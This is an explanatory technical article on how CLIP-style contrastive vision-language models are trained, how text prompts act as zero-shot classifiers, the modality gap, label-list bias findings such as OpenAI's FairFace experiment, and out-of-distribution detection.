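# How CLIP-style vision-language models classify images zero-shot, what prompts do, and how the models can be attacked

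## How contrastive vision-language models are trained

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One network turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. OpenAI trained the pair on images and captions from the web so that an image and its own caption get similar vectors. A user can then sort images into classes by typing the class names, with no labelled examples. CLIP and the many models other groups have since built like it are called contrastive vision-language models. Engineers use them to search photo collections and filter training data, and they build the image network into chatbots that accept pictures.

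### Fixed classes and two encoders

A conventional image classifier has a fixed set of outputs. Its body turns the image into a vector, and its last layer holds one set of weights for each class. ImageNet, the dataset behind most such classifiers, has 1,000 classes in its usual form, so an ImageNet model produces 1,000 scores and assigns one of those labels to every picture, even if none fits. Adding another class requires collecting labelled pictures, adding an output layer and training again. Labelling is expensive. The full ImageNet needed more than 25,000 workers to annotate 14 million images for 22,000 categories, according to *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model.

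Some groups had already replaced paid labels with cheap ones, such as the hashtags under Instagram photos, and trained on as many as 3.5 billion pictures. But Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) point out in the CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, that these groups still chose the classes beforehand (1,000 in one project, 18,291 in another) and kept the fixed last layer.

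CLIP has two encoders, networks that turn an input into a vector called an embedding, and no class layer. For the image encoder, Radford and colleagues tried both a ResNet, which is a convolutional network, and a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into small square patches and processes them as a sequence. The text encoder is a Transformer, the architecture behind language models. Its base version has 63 million parameters and accepts at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its activations at the end-of-text marker represent the whole text. A learned linear map at the end of each encoder brings both vectors to the same size, between 512 and 1,024 numbers in the models OpenAI released.

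The image and text encoders run separately, and the program compares their output vectors only at the end. This saves computation, because an operator can embed a million photos once, store the vectors and compare them with any text later. It also means that this one comparison is the model's only source of information about how an image and a text relate.

### One training step

The program draws a batch of N image-caption pairs and runs each image through the image encoder and each caption through the text encoder, producing one vector for each. It divides each vector by its length, so that all of them have length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The program computes this similarity for all N × N combinations of image and caption and multiplies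 each one by a single learned scale, γ.

Lay the results out as a table with a row for each image and a column for each caption, and the N true pairs lie on the diagonal. A softmax turns each row into probabilities that add up to 1. The penalty for the row, its cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability on the true caption. The program does the same down the columns, where each caption has to pick out its image, and averages everything:

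$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\gamma\, v_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\gamma\, v_i\cdot t_j}} + \log\frac{e^{\gamma\, v_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\gamma\, v_j\cdot t_i}}\right]$$

Here $v_i$ is the embedding of image i and $t_i$ is the embedding of its caption. Gradient descent adjusts both encoders, the two linear maps and γ to lower the loss.

Take a batch of three, with invented cosine similarities and γ = 10:

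| | "a dog on the beach" | "the harbour at dusk" | "fishing boats at anchor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog photo | **0.5** | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| harbour photo | 0.1 | **0.4** | 0.3 |
| boat photo | 0.2 | 0.3 | **0.3** |

The dog photo's scaled scores are 5, 2 and 1, and their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7. The true caption gets a probability of 148.4 / 158.5 = 0.94, which gives a penalty of 0.066. The harbour photo's true caption gets 0.71 (penalty 0.349), and the boat photo's gets only 0.42 (penalty 0.862). Down the columns, the true images get 0.94, 0.67 and 0.47, with penalties of 0.066, 0.408 and 0.759. The mean of the six penalties is 0.418. If all the similarities were equal, the mean would be ln 3, or 1.099.

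The two seaside pairs account for nearly all of the loss and nearly all of the learning. In each row, the gradient pushes down each wrong caption's score in proportion to the probability the model gave that caption. For the harbour photo, the model gave 0.26 to the boats caption, which nearly fits, and 0.035 to the dog caption, so the push on the boats caption is about seven times as strong.

The scale γ magnifies existing differences in similarity, so doubling it to 20 would cut the loss to 0.290 without changing any vector. A larger γ cannot break the tie in the boat photo's row, where the penalty would always stay above ln 2 (0.693). Only the encoders can break it, by picking up a feature that separates boats from harbours. In CLIP, γ started at about 14 (the reciprocal of a "temperature" of 0.07), and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable.

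The harbour at dusk in the example may well have fishing boats in it, but the loss would still count the boats caption as wrong. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) concede that the assumption that captions of other images in the batch do not fit is "usually noisy and imperfect", though developers generally still train with it.

Kihyuk Sohn introduced this loss in 2016 for learning similarity measures, and it became popular in 2018 under the name InfoNCE. In 2020, ConVIRT applied it to medical images and their accompanying text. Radford and colleagues describe CLIP as a simplified ConVIRT. CLIP differed mainly in scale, since ConVIRT and its contemporaries were trained on one or two hundred thousand images.

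### Why OpenAI chose matching over caption writing

OpenAI first trained an image network and a text Transformer together to predict an image's caption word by word, but this approach scaled badly. Radford and colleagues compared how quickly different training methods improved zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. The caption-writing Transformer, which already used twice as much compute as its image encoder, learned about three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted which words occur in the caption, regardless of order (a "bag of words"). They then kept the bag-of-words text encoding but trained the model to match images with captions instead of predicting the words, which made learning another four times faster. Because both models used the same text encoding, this speedup came from the change in training objective.

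They explain that people write all kinds of things next to a photo, which makes the exact words very hard to predict. Suppose a picture of a puppy has the caption "Bella's first summer". Training penalizes a caption-writing model for failing to guess "Bella", which the picture can't reveal. A matching model only has to rank that caption above the others in the batch, and the word "summer" and a name that sounds like a pet's may be enough for that.

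The two factors multiply to twelve, but that figure is rough. OpenAI put the advantage of the contrastive objective at 4 to 10 times, based on small and medium-sized experiments. Switching the image encoder from a ResNet to a Vision Transformer cut the compute needed by a further factor of three. These numbers measure only how much compute a model needs to learn to classify, not whether writing captions teaches it anything else useful. Later developers concluded that it does.

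### The training set and the batch

Radford and colleagues built their own dataset of 400 million image-text pairs because no existing one was large enough. MS-COCO and Visual Genome, which had careful human annotations, contained roughly 100,000 training photos each. YFCC100M had 100 million photos from the web, but many of the "titles" were camera file names, and only 15 million photos remained after the team kept those with English titles or descriptions.

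To cover as many visual concepts as possible, OpenAI searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. The list started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. OpenAI then added common two-word combinations, the titles of frequently searched Wikipedia articles, and any remaining entries from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. Each query could contribute up to 20,000 pairs, a cap that kept a few very common words from dominating the dataset. The average was 800 pairs per query, so most queries must have fallen far short of the cap.

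OpenAI never released the dataset and described the selection only briefly. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a project led from Meta, sets out the procedure as an algorithm. The algorithm counts how many captions contain each entry on the list. It keeps every caption that contains an entry with a count below a threshold. For entries above the threshold, the chance of keeping a caption is the threshold divided by the count. At a threshold of 20,000, a word found in two million captions would give each of them a 1% chance of being kept, but a caption that also contains an entry below the threshold is always kept.

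Training used batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones, and each step computed about a billion similarities between images and captions. Each model went through the data 32 times, which came to 12.8 billion pairs over about 390,000 steps. The largest Vision Transformer took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors.

Batch size matters more in contrastive training than in ordinary training because the other pairs in the batch determine how hard the task is. With three random captions, almost any knowledge of dogs is enough to match a photo of a dog on a beach to its caption. With 32,768, there will be other dogs, other beaches and quite possibly another dog on a beach. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, another Meta project, add that a model can learn something new from the same pair each time it recurs, because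 the rest of the batch is different. When they doubled the batch from about 32,000 to 64,000, accuracy rose by 0.6 points on ImageNet and by 1.1 points on an average of six test sets (ImageNet and five harder or altered ones). They also doubled the total number of pairs processed, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the larger batch.

### From CLIP to the models of 2025 and 2026

According to *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026), most of CLIP's successors have changed the data, the loss or the architecture but kept the two-encoder design.

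The best-known change to the loss is the sigmoid loss of Zhai and colleagues, whose model is called SigLIP. It treats each cell of the table as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the caption belongs to the image. The probability of a yes is σ(γs + b), where s is the cosine similarity, b is a learned offset, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Almost every cell is a no, so b starts at −10, which gives two vectors at right angles a probability of about one in 22,000 of being a pair. In a batch of 32,768, the true share is one in 32,768. No cell's loss depends on the sum of its row or column, so the chips can work through the table in small blocks and need much less memory.

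The sigmoid version did clearly better than the softmax version at batch sizes under about 16,000, and the gap closed as batches grew. Zhai and colleagues trained one variant, with a frozen image encoder, at batch sizes up to a million and found little further gain beyond 32,000. Some developers still use larger batches, as the table below shows. Longer training may be part of the reason, since very large batches helped only on long schedules in the same experiments.

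In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) brought back caption writing as an auxiliary training task. They attached a text decoder that writes captions and locates the objects mentioned in them, because earlier work had found that this improves localization and the reading of text in images. They left the decoder out of the released model. In the last fifth of training, they also added losses that make the encoder's output for part of an image agree with its output for the whole.

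Developers disagree about how to select training data. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, was trained on the public LAION collections, whose makers used OpenAI's CLIP to remove image-text pairs that seemed to match badly. Chuang and colleagues object that this amounts to copying an existing model, including its preferences, and they select pairs using word lists alone. They are promoting a rival method, but they are right that data filtered with CLIP inherits its preferences.

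MetaCLIP 2 uses a separate word list for each of more than 300 languages, because a word like "mit" means different things in German and English. Only 44% of its training pairs are English. In earlier models, adding other languages made results in English worse. Chuang and colleagues found that it instead improved ImageNet results by about one point when they used a larger encoder and enlarged the batch so that the model still processed as many English pairs as before. With only one of these changes, English results still got worse.

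Later models also handle image size and shape differently. Most of the original CLIP models took a square of 224 × 224 pixels, whatever the shape of the photo. One variant of SigLIP 2 accepts several resolutions and keeps the image's proportions almost exactly. The Perception Encoder's training starts with images 98 pixels on a side and increases the size in stages to as much as 448. Using smaller images first saves compute early in training.

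| Model | Pairs processed in training | Pairs per batch | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021), Radford and colleagues | 12.8 billion | 32,768 | softmax |
| SigLIP 2 (2025), Tschannen and colleagues | 40 billion | about 32,000 | sigmoid |
| Perception Encoder (2025), Bolya and colleagues | 86 billion | about 131,000 | softmax |
| MetaCLIP 2 (2025), Chuang and colleagues | 29 billion | about 75,000 | softmax |
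| Clipstral (2026), *Clipstral* (2026) | about 55 billion | about 150,000 | softmax |

All four successors are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters. The newest, Clipstral, comes from the French company Mistral and uses exactly the loss formula given above. Its image training ran for 370,000 steps, close to CLIP's number, but each step covered between four and five times as many pairs, drawn from a pool of 7.6 billion.

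Mistral started both of Clipstral's encoders from networks it had already trained without a contrastive loss, whereas OpenAI trained CLIP's from scratch. Clipstral takes images at their native size and shape, handles video, and embeds text of any length in many languages. Its text encoder is correspondingly large, with 783 million of the model's 1.24 billion parameters, whereas in OpenAI's largest Vision Transformer model the image encoder was more than twice the size of the text encoder. *Clipstral* compares the model with 13 other open-weight models of up to 4 billion parameters. It came first at finding images and videos from text and text from images and videos, and second at classifying images, behind the largest Perception Encoder.

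## How a text prompt becomes a classifier

To classify photos with CLIP, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a van". The program embeds the texts and the photo and picks the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the photo's. During training, CLIP learned to match each image in a batch to its caption and each caption to its image. Classification repeats the image-to-caption task, with the class texts in place of the captions.

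Write v for the photo's embedding, $t_c$ for the embedding of the text for class c, and γ for the learned scale. The probability of class c is

$$p(c \mid v) = \frac{e^{\gamma\, v\cdot t_c}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma\, v\cdot t_k}}$$

where the sum runs over all the classes the user has listed.

### Text embeddings as classifier weights

The last layer of a conventional classifier computes a score $w_c \cdot v + b_c$ for each class and applies a softmax. It learns the weights $w_c$ and the bias $b_c$ from labelled pictures. The formula above is the same calculation with $w_c = \gamma t_c$ and no bias. Radford and colleagues therefore describe zero-shot CLIP as a multinomial logistic regression, a linear classifier, whose weights come from another network, the text encoder. They trace the idea to work from 2013 and 2015. On this reading, each training batch is a small classification dataset in which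 every caption is a class with one picture, and the text encoder produces the classifier weights for each batch.

Adding a class takes one pass through the text encoder. The program can store the vectors for a label list and reuse them for every later image, so running a text-generated classifier takes no more computation than running a conventional one.

A conventional classifier can learn that vans are rarer than cars and lower the bias for "van", so that an image needs stronger evidence to get that label. CLIP has no bias terms, and because all text vectors have length 1, it can't favour a class by giving it longer weights either. Any advantage one label has over another must come from the direction of its vector.

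Here is an example with invented embeddings of only three numbers each. A photo of a small van has the embedding (0.95, 0.24, −0.20), and the user has listed three classes:

| Class | Text embedding | Similarity to photo | Probability at γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | (0.60, 0, 0.80) | 0.41 | 31% |
| van | (0.48, 0.64, 0.60) | 0.49 | 69% |
| bus | (0, 0.60, 0.80) | −0.02 | 0.4% |

The similarity for "car", for instance, is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.24 × 0 − 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.41.

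The model labels the photo a van if $v \cdot (t_{van} - t_{car})$ is positive and a car if it is negative. The difference between the two text vectors is (−0.12, 0.64, −0.20). The boundary between the classes is the plane through the origin perpendicular to that difference, and the photo lies on the van side, with a score difference of 0.08. The second coordinate has the most influence on the classification because the two text vectors differ most there. The first coordinate is large in both text vectors but has little effect because its values are nearly the same.

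The scale γ doesn't move this plane, but it changes the probabilities. At γ = 100, its maximum in training, the model would give the same photo a 99.97% probability of being a van.

### The gap between images and texts

CLIP-style models place images in one region of the embedding space and texts in another, so a photo of a van does not lie right beside the text "van". Researchers call this clear separation the modality gap. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) put photos and captions into a single index and searched for each photo's caption and each caption's photo. The search scored 0.0002 on a ranking scale from 0 to 1, with other photos ranking above a photo's own caption.

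Most of this separation lies along a single direction. Sharma and Saxena tested 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, using CLIP and SigLIP models, and found that one direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. An embedding's position along that direction was enough to tell images from texts perfectly. In the van example, this direction is the third coordinate, which is 0.60 to 0.80 for the texts and −0.20 for the photo.

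Classification works anyway because it never asks whether a photo is closer to a text than to another photo. It compares one photo with several texts, and only the differences between those scores matter. Suppose someone adds the same vector u to every text vector:

$$v \cdot (t_c + u) = v \cdot t_c + v \cdot u$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. In the example, subtracting (0, 0, 0.60) from all three text vectors moves them towards the photo and raises each similarity by 0.12, to 0.53, 0.61 and 0.10, but the probabilities don't change.

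The cancellation fails once the program rescales the shifted vectors to length 1, as cosine similarity requires. After the subtraction, the vectors for "car" and "bus" have length 0.63 and the one for "van" has length 0.80. Dividing by these lengths gives similarities of 0.84 for "car", 0.76 for "bus" and 0.16 for "van", so the program classifies the van as a car. Rescaling would not change the ranking if all the class vectors had the same coordinate along the direction of the shift, because the shifted vectors would then have equal lengths. Here that coordinate is 0.60 for "van" and 0.80 for the other two.

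If the program subtracts u from the photo's vector instead of from the texts' vectors, the score for class c drops by $u \cdot t_c$. This amount can differ between classes, so it acts as the bias that CLIP's classifier otherwise lacks. Sharma and Saxena subtracted the average image's position along the gap from every image, using three encoders on five datasets, and 27% of the predictions changed. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.7%, since 7.8% of images went from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right. Class names evidently sit at different positions along the gap in these encoders. A shared offset that cancels explains why zero-shot classification is possible, but this explanation is too crude to predict what happens when someone alters the gap.

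#### Where the gap comes from

The same cancellation helps explain how training can leave a gap. The softmax loss depends only on differences within each row and column of the similarity table, so adding a constant to every cell leaves it unchanged. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) observe that a randomly initialised CLIP starts with its images and texts in two tight clusters, far apart. According to their analysis, early training flattens each cluster along the line that joins them. After that, the gradient along this line is almost zero, so training aligns images with captions only in the remaining directions, and the loss can approach zero while the gap remains.

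Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) give a rival account in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*. They prove that the loss is lowest when there is no gap, even if each modality starts in its own narrow cone. In their theory, a gap remains only if images and texts have collapsed into different subspaces, each with fewer dimensions than the full space, and the gap equals the smallest angle between those subspaces. However, Chowers and colleagues also obtained a gap in simulations whose starting points were spread equally in all directions. The theories conflict less than they seem to, because Yi and colleagues describe the lowest point of the loss, while Chowers and colleagues describe where gradient descent stops.

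An experiment in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) counts against any explanation of the modality gap that requires a gap at the start. They trained two image encoders with the same architecture and identical starting weights on differently distorted copies of handwritten digits. The two sets of embeddings overlapped at first, but at a temperature of 0.01 (a scale of γ = 100, about where CLIP's ends up) they separated almost at once. Two independent encoders and a large scale were enough to create a gap, even though both encoders processed images. At high temperatures, the loss did not create one.

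#### Whether closing it helps

Closing the gap between image and text vectors can lower or raise classification accuracy, depending on the method. When Sharma and Saxena deleted the gap coordinate and rescaled the vectors, accuracy fell by 9.1 points. Subtracting the average image vector from every image vector and the average text vector from every text vector, then rescaling, raised accuracy by 2.5 points. This is probably because subtracting the average image removes each label's average score over all images, so a label that matches every image fairly well no longer has an advantage.

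Chowers and colleagues moved the text vectors towards the image vectors, using only the part of the gap at right angles to the differences between the texts, and did not rescale them. Accuracy stayed the same, as their theory predicts, but predictions were more stable when they added noise to the text vectors or stored the embeddings at low precision. They assign each image to the text at the smallest distance. For an image vector $v$ and a text vector $t$, an error $\varepsilon$ in $t$ changes the squared distance by $-2(v - t)\cdot\varepsilon + \lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2$, so the same error matters less when image and text are closer together. The shift would not help a program that compares plain dot products, because it adds the same amount to every text's score.

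Mager and colleagues changed the training instead, using other images as well as captions as wrong answers for an image. CLIP fine-tuned on captioned photos with this loss had a smaller gap and higher zero-shot accuracy on all four test sets than CLIP fine-tuned with the usual loss. But two other ways of shrinking the gap during training, a higher temperature and extra penalty terms, did not bring the same improvement. Earlier research summarised in *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) also found that a smaller gap helped image-text search, while zero-shot accuracy depended more on how evenly the embeddings spread over the space. The evidence so far gives little reason to think that the gap itself limits classification.

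### The label list

A text-generated classifier can only assign a label that its user has listed. If the user deletes "van" from the example, the classifier labels the same photo "car" with a probability of 98.6%, up from 31%. The photo's similarity to "car" is still 0.41, but the probability rises because the main competing label was removed.

The reverse problem, that a label can get a high probability despite fitting the image very poorly, is just as serious. Suppose a photo of a teapot has similarities of 0.01, 0.09 and −0.42 to the three labels, each 0.40 lower (to within rounding) than the van photo's. The softmax cancels that difference too, so the van label gets a probability of 69%. A high probability means that one label fits much better than the others on the list.

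CLIP has no built-in "none of these" option. Adding the phrase as a label doesn't create one, because the text encoder turns it into another vector, which matches images whose embeddings happen to point in a similar direction. A sigmoid model such as SigLIP can give every label a low probability, but a program that picks the highest will still return a label for an image that fits none of them.

Setting a minimum probability is only a partial solution, because a threshold's effect depends on the number of labels. Radford and colleagues gave CLIP photos of members of the US Congress and a list of 300 occupations. With a threshold of 4%, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, labels such as "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. An even split across 300 labels gives each one 0.33%, so a label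 needs only 1.5 times an even share to pass 0.5%.

#### OpenAI's experiment with faces

The same paper gives striking evidence of the effect a label list can have. Radford and colleagues had CLIP sort 10,000 photos from FairFace, a collection of face photos balanced by race, gender and age, to see whose faces would get degrading labels. They used 21 labels. Fourteen were demographic, combining FairFace's seven race categories with its two genders. The others were "thief", "criminal", "suspicious person", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan".

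CLIP assigned a non-human label to 4.9% of the photos. The rate was about 14% for people in FairFace's "Black" category and under 8% for every other category. CLIP assigned the crime-related labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. By race, the rate for these labels ranged from 1.3% in the "East Asian" category to 24.9% in the "White" category.

The model applied both kinds of label most often to people under 20. The list's demographic labels were all for men or women, with none for children, so the researchers added the label "child" and ran the test again. The table combines figures from the paper with the figure for the youngest group, which comes from Radford and colleagues' conference slides.

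| Age | Crime-related or non-human label, original list | Same, with "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3% | 2.3% |
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

Adding a label doesn't change the similarity between a photo and any other label. Photos left the degrading categories only because "child" scored higher, and they would all return if a user removed "child". The added label therefore eliminated most of the harmful outputs for small children, but it did not change the associations that had put their faces closer to "thief" or "animal" than to any of the demographic labels. It made almost no difference for adults. Radford and colleagues conclude that the choice of classes, which CLIP leaves to the user, can largely determine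 how such a model performs and what biases it shows.

### Detecting images outside the list

Since the classifier always picks one of the listed classes, developers add a second step, usually called out-of-distribution detection, to decide whether an image belongs to any of them. The detector computes a score for each image and rejects those below a threshold. Researchers commonly set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the images that belong, and report the share of outside images it wrongly accepts. A lower share is better, and a detector that assigned scores at random would wrongly accept 95%.

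MCM, a method from 2022, uses the highest softmax probability, calculated with a small γ. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) show that this is very nearly the best similarity minus the average similarity over the list, a difference they call sharpness. Sharpness can't detect the teapot problem, because lowering all the similarities equally doesn't change the difference. The obvious alternative is the best similarity itself, which they call the level.

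Neither MCM nor the level is better on every dataset. With a list of 200 bird species, MCM wrongly accepted 23% of outside images and the level only 2%. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes the order reversed, at 60% for MCM and 73% for the level. The length of the list is part of the reason. When De la Jara and colleagues varied the number of ImageNet classes, the level fell further behind as the list grew, because an outside image has more chances to resemble something on a long list. But MCM did little better than chance on satellite images and line drawings, where even images that belong to a listed class don't match any label sharply.

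A second family of methods supplies the missing competitors. NegLabel, from 2024, takes thousands of words from WordNet that are far in meaning from the listed classes and adds them to the softmax as "negative" labels. Its score is the share of the total that goes to the real ones:

$$S(v) = \frac{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{list}} e^{\gamma\, v\cdot t_c}}{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{list}} e^{\gamma\, v\cdot t_c} + \sum_{n\,\in\,\text{negatives}} e^{\gamma\, v\cdot t_n}}$$

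A photo of a teapot can now match a label outside the class list. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares methods using ImageNet's classes as the list and four other image collections as the source of outside images. On average, MCM wrongly accepted 43.9% of the outside images and NegLabel 25.4%.

Xu and colleagues also found a weakness in NegLabel that stems from the modality gap. NegLabel chooses negative words whose text vectors are far from those of the real labels, but the detector later compares these words with images, and a word can be far from a label and still close to the label's pictures. In one example, a picture of a triceratops matched "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than it matched "triceratops". Their method, InterNeg, instead measures the distance from each candidate word to the average embedding of 16 example images per class.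 While running, it also turns images it has confidently rejected into further negative text vectors. InterNeg reduced the error to 14.0%, but it needs example images of every class, which makes it less convenient than a classifier made from text alone.

Most of the outside images behind these averages look quite different from the listed classes. On a benchmark that separates easy and hard cases, InterNeg wrongly accepted 17.0% of the images from distant categories and 65.4% of those from similar ones. With vans on the list, a detector of this kind will usually reject a teapot but accept most minibuses. Short, specialised lists are easier. *Vision Also You Need* (2026), which uses a multimodal language model, reports an average error of 4.3% with lists of birds, cars, foods and pets, but again for outside images from distant categories.

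Results on one list of classes also don't reliably predict results on another. De la Jara and colleagues ran seven detectors on 17 datasets, and each detector wrongly accepted more than 80% of outside images on at least one dataset. With its extra words, NegLabel did 13 points better than MCM on ImageNet's classes but 38 points worse on handwritten digits. It picks nearly the same extra words for any list, and those words happen to suit ImageNet.

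De la Jara and colleagues propose accepting an image only if it looks normal on several measures at once. They take 1,000 unlabelled images that belong to the label list and rank a new image against them on the original detector's score, on level and on sharpness. The lowest of the three ranks determines whether the image is accepted. Averaged over five benchmark tasks, this cut MCM's error from 42.6% to 30.5%, though it still lets in about three in ten outside images. It also narrowed the differences between detectors, so a bad initial choice matters less. The researchers advise testing a detector again whenever the label list's subject or the underlying model changes.

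## What zero-shot means and how accurate it is

OpenAI calls CLIP's classification zero-shot, meaning that the model was not trained on labelled examples from the test dataset. Researchers also use the term for recognising classes that are missing from the training labels, and for doing a task the model was never trained to do. The conclusions an accuracy figure supports depend on which of these it measures.

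### Unseen classes, datasets and tasks

In the older field of "zero-shot learning", models have to recognise classes they weren't trained on. A typical model is trained on labelled photos of some animals and a list of each animal's attributes, such as stripes or hooves. It then has to recognise other animals from their attributes alone. Mehta and Harchaoui point out in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (2025) that this generally works only for new classes described with the same attributes.

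The test classes are supposed to be absent from training, but researchers often broke this rule by accident. Xian, Schiele and Akata (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, warned that some published results were flawed because the networks had already been trained on the test classes. A longer paper, also titled *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), counts the test classes that also appear in ImageNet, the dataset researchers usually used for pretraining. In one animal benchmark, six of the ten "unseen" classes were in ImageNet, including the chimpanzee and the leopard. Every method was more accurate on the overlapping classes.

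Handling unseen tasks is a more ambitious goal. *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks* (Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio, 2008) describes a hypothetical agent that must solve a problem from a specification, with very few examples or none. The paper's own experiments were on character recognition and drug discovery.

In CLIP's tests, "zero-shot transfer" refers to performance on unseen datasets. Radford and colleagues use this as a stand-in for performance on unseen tasks, though they admit it is a loose one. One of their datasets, SVHN, consists of house numbers from Google Street View, so it tests a recognisable task, reading street numbers. CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of tiny photos of ten kinds of object, and they find it unclear what real task it represents. On datasets like CIFAR-10, they say, zero-shot accuracy mostly measures how well CLIP copes with a change in the source and style of the images.

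Mehta and Harchaoui write that CLIP moved the field's goal from unseen classes to unseen tasks. This describes the ambition fairly, but most of CLIP's tests use a familiar task, naming what a photo shows, with a new set of photos. CLIP's accuracy could be close to chance at judging the distance to the nearest car, a task that web captions rarely cover.

### Were the classes really new?

*An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) questions whether such tests should count as zero-shot. If the model does well mainly on concepts in its training data, it may have been indirectly trained for the test.

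By the older definition, CLIP's ImageNet result would not count as zero-shot, because the classes were not new to the model. OpenAI collected training pairs using a list of search terms that included every entry in WordNet, and ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet. OpenAI had therefore searched for captions containing the names of the classes it later tested the model on, although captions are much noisier than labels.

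Handwritten digits come closer to testing CLIP on unfamiliar images. Radford and colleagues found almost no training images resembling those in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. CLIP classified 88% of the digits correctly, which is worse than a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. The researchers conclude that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem that deep learning generalises poorly to unfamiliar data. The approach instead relies on training with so much data that nothing is unfamiliar, which they call "a naive assumption".

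I think the objection is right about the word "zero-shot" but does less damage to the method's usefulness.

Zero-shot classification saves people the work of labelling their photos, whether or not the web had captions for similar ones. But 76% accuracy on ImageNet is a poor guide to how accurately a model recognizes concepts that captions rarely mention.

Another problem is that OpenAI used labelled test data while developing CLIP, though not to train it. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly checked accuracy on full validation sets, which often contain thousands of labelled images that a real zero-shot user would not have. They also describe their main collection of 27 datasets as "somewhat haphazardly assembled" and adapted to what CLIP can do. Choosing between designs by validation accuracy gives a model far less information than training on the labels would, but it can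 still inflate the results, and they don't estimate by how much.

### From 11.5% to 76.2% on ImageNet

Visual N-Grams was, as far as OpenAI knew, the first system to attempt zero-shot transfer to standard image datasets. In *Learning Visual N-Grams from Web Data*, Li, Jabri and colleagues (2016) trained a convolutional network on about 30 million Flickr photos to predict phrases from users' comments. Its dictionary held 142,806 phrases of one to five words, each with its own learned vector. To classify a photo, the system looked up the class names in the dictionary and picked the one with the highest score.

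Visual N-Grams classified 11.5% of ImageNet photos correctly, compared with 0.1% for always guessing the same class. Only 326 of the 1,000 class names were in its dictionary, and its accuracy on those classes was 35.2%. That is equivalent to about 115 of the 1,000 classes, so the overall score is what would be expected if the model failed on every class outside the dictionary. CLIP doesn't have this limit because its text encoder can produce a vector for any short text. Visual N-Grams also had an advantage that CLIP did not, because Li and colleagues started with a network already trained on ImageNet's labelled photos.

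In 2021, the best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet photos correctly zero-shot. This matched the original ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015 trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photos. The best ImageNet model of the time, also trained with labels, scored 88.4%. The correct class was among CLIP's top five guesses for 95% of the photos.

Much of the improvement over Visual N-Grams' 11.5% came from scale. By OpenAI's estimates, CLIP had ten times as much training data, used nearly 100 times as much computation per prediction and probably used over 1,000 times as much in training. Radford and colleagues also trained a small CLIP from scratch on the Flickr collection that Visual N-Grams had used. It matched the older system's ImageNet score within a day on a single graphics processor. CLIP's method was therefore efficient too, but this experiment doesn't show how much of the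 remaining gain came from the method and how much from scale.

### Comparisons with classifiers trained on labels

Radford and colleagues also compared zero-shot CLIP with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on frozen image embeddings using labelled examples. For each of 27 datasets, they trained a probe on ResNet-50 embeddings using all the labelled training data. Zero-shot CLIP used none of these labels and outperformed the probe on 16 of the datasets.

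The gap between zero-shot CLIP and the ResNet-50 probe varied widely. CLIP was more than 20 points ahead on car models and on dishes of food, and 14.5 points ahead on Kinetics-700, a large set of video clips of human actions. It was more than 10 points behind on flower species and aircraft variants, and also did badly on satellite images, tumour detection and German traffic signs. Radford and colleagues suspect the differences between specialised datasets mostly reflect how much CLIP's captions and ImageNet's labels each covered the subject. The probe was also a fairly weak baseline. They estimated that zero-shot CLIP would need about 1,000 times more compute to match the best specialised systems of the time across their tests.

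Comparing zero-shot CLIP with a probe on CLIP's own embeddings is cleaner, because the two classifiers differ only in whether their weights come from the text encoder or from labelled photos. Across 20 datasets, zero-shot CLIP matched the average accuracy of a probe trained on four photos per class.

The number of labelled photos needed varied widely around that average, with a median of 5.4 per class. On flowers and on one set of satellite images, one photo per class was enough to beat zero-shot classification from text. Matching it took 16 photos per class on ImageNet and an estimated 184 on another dataset.

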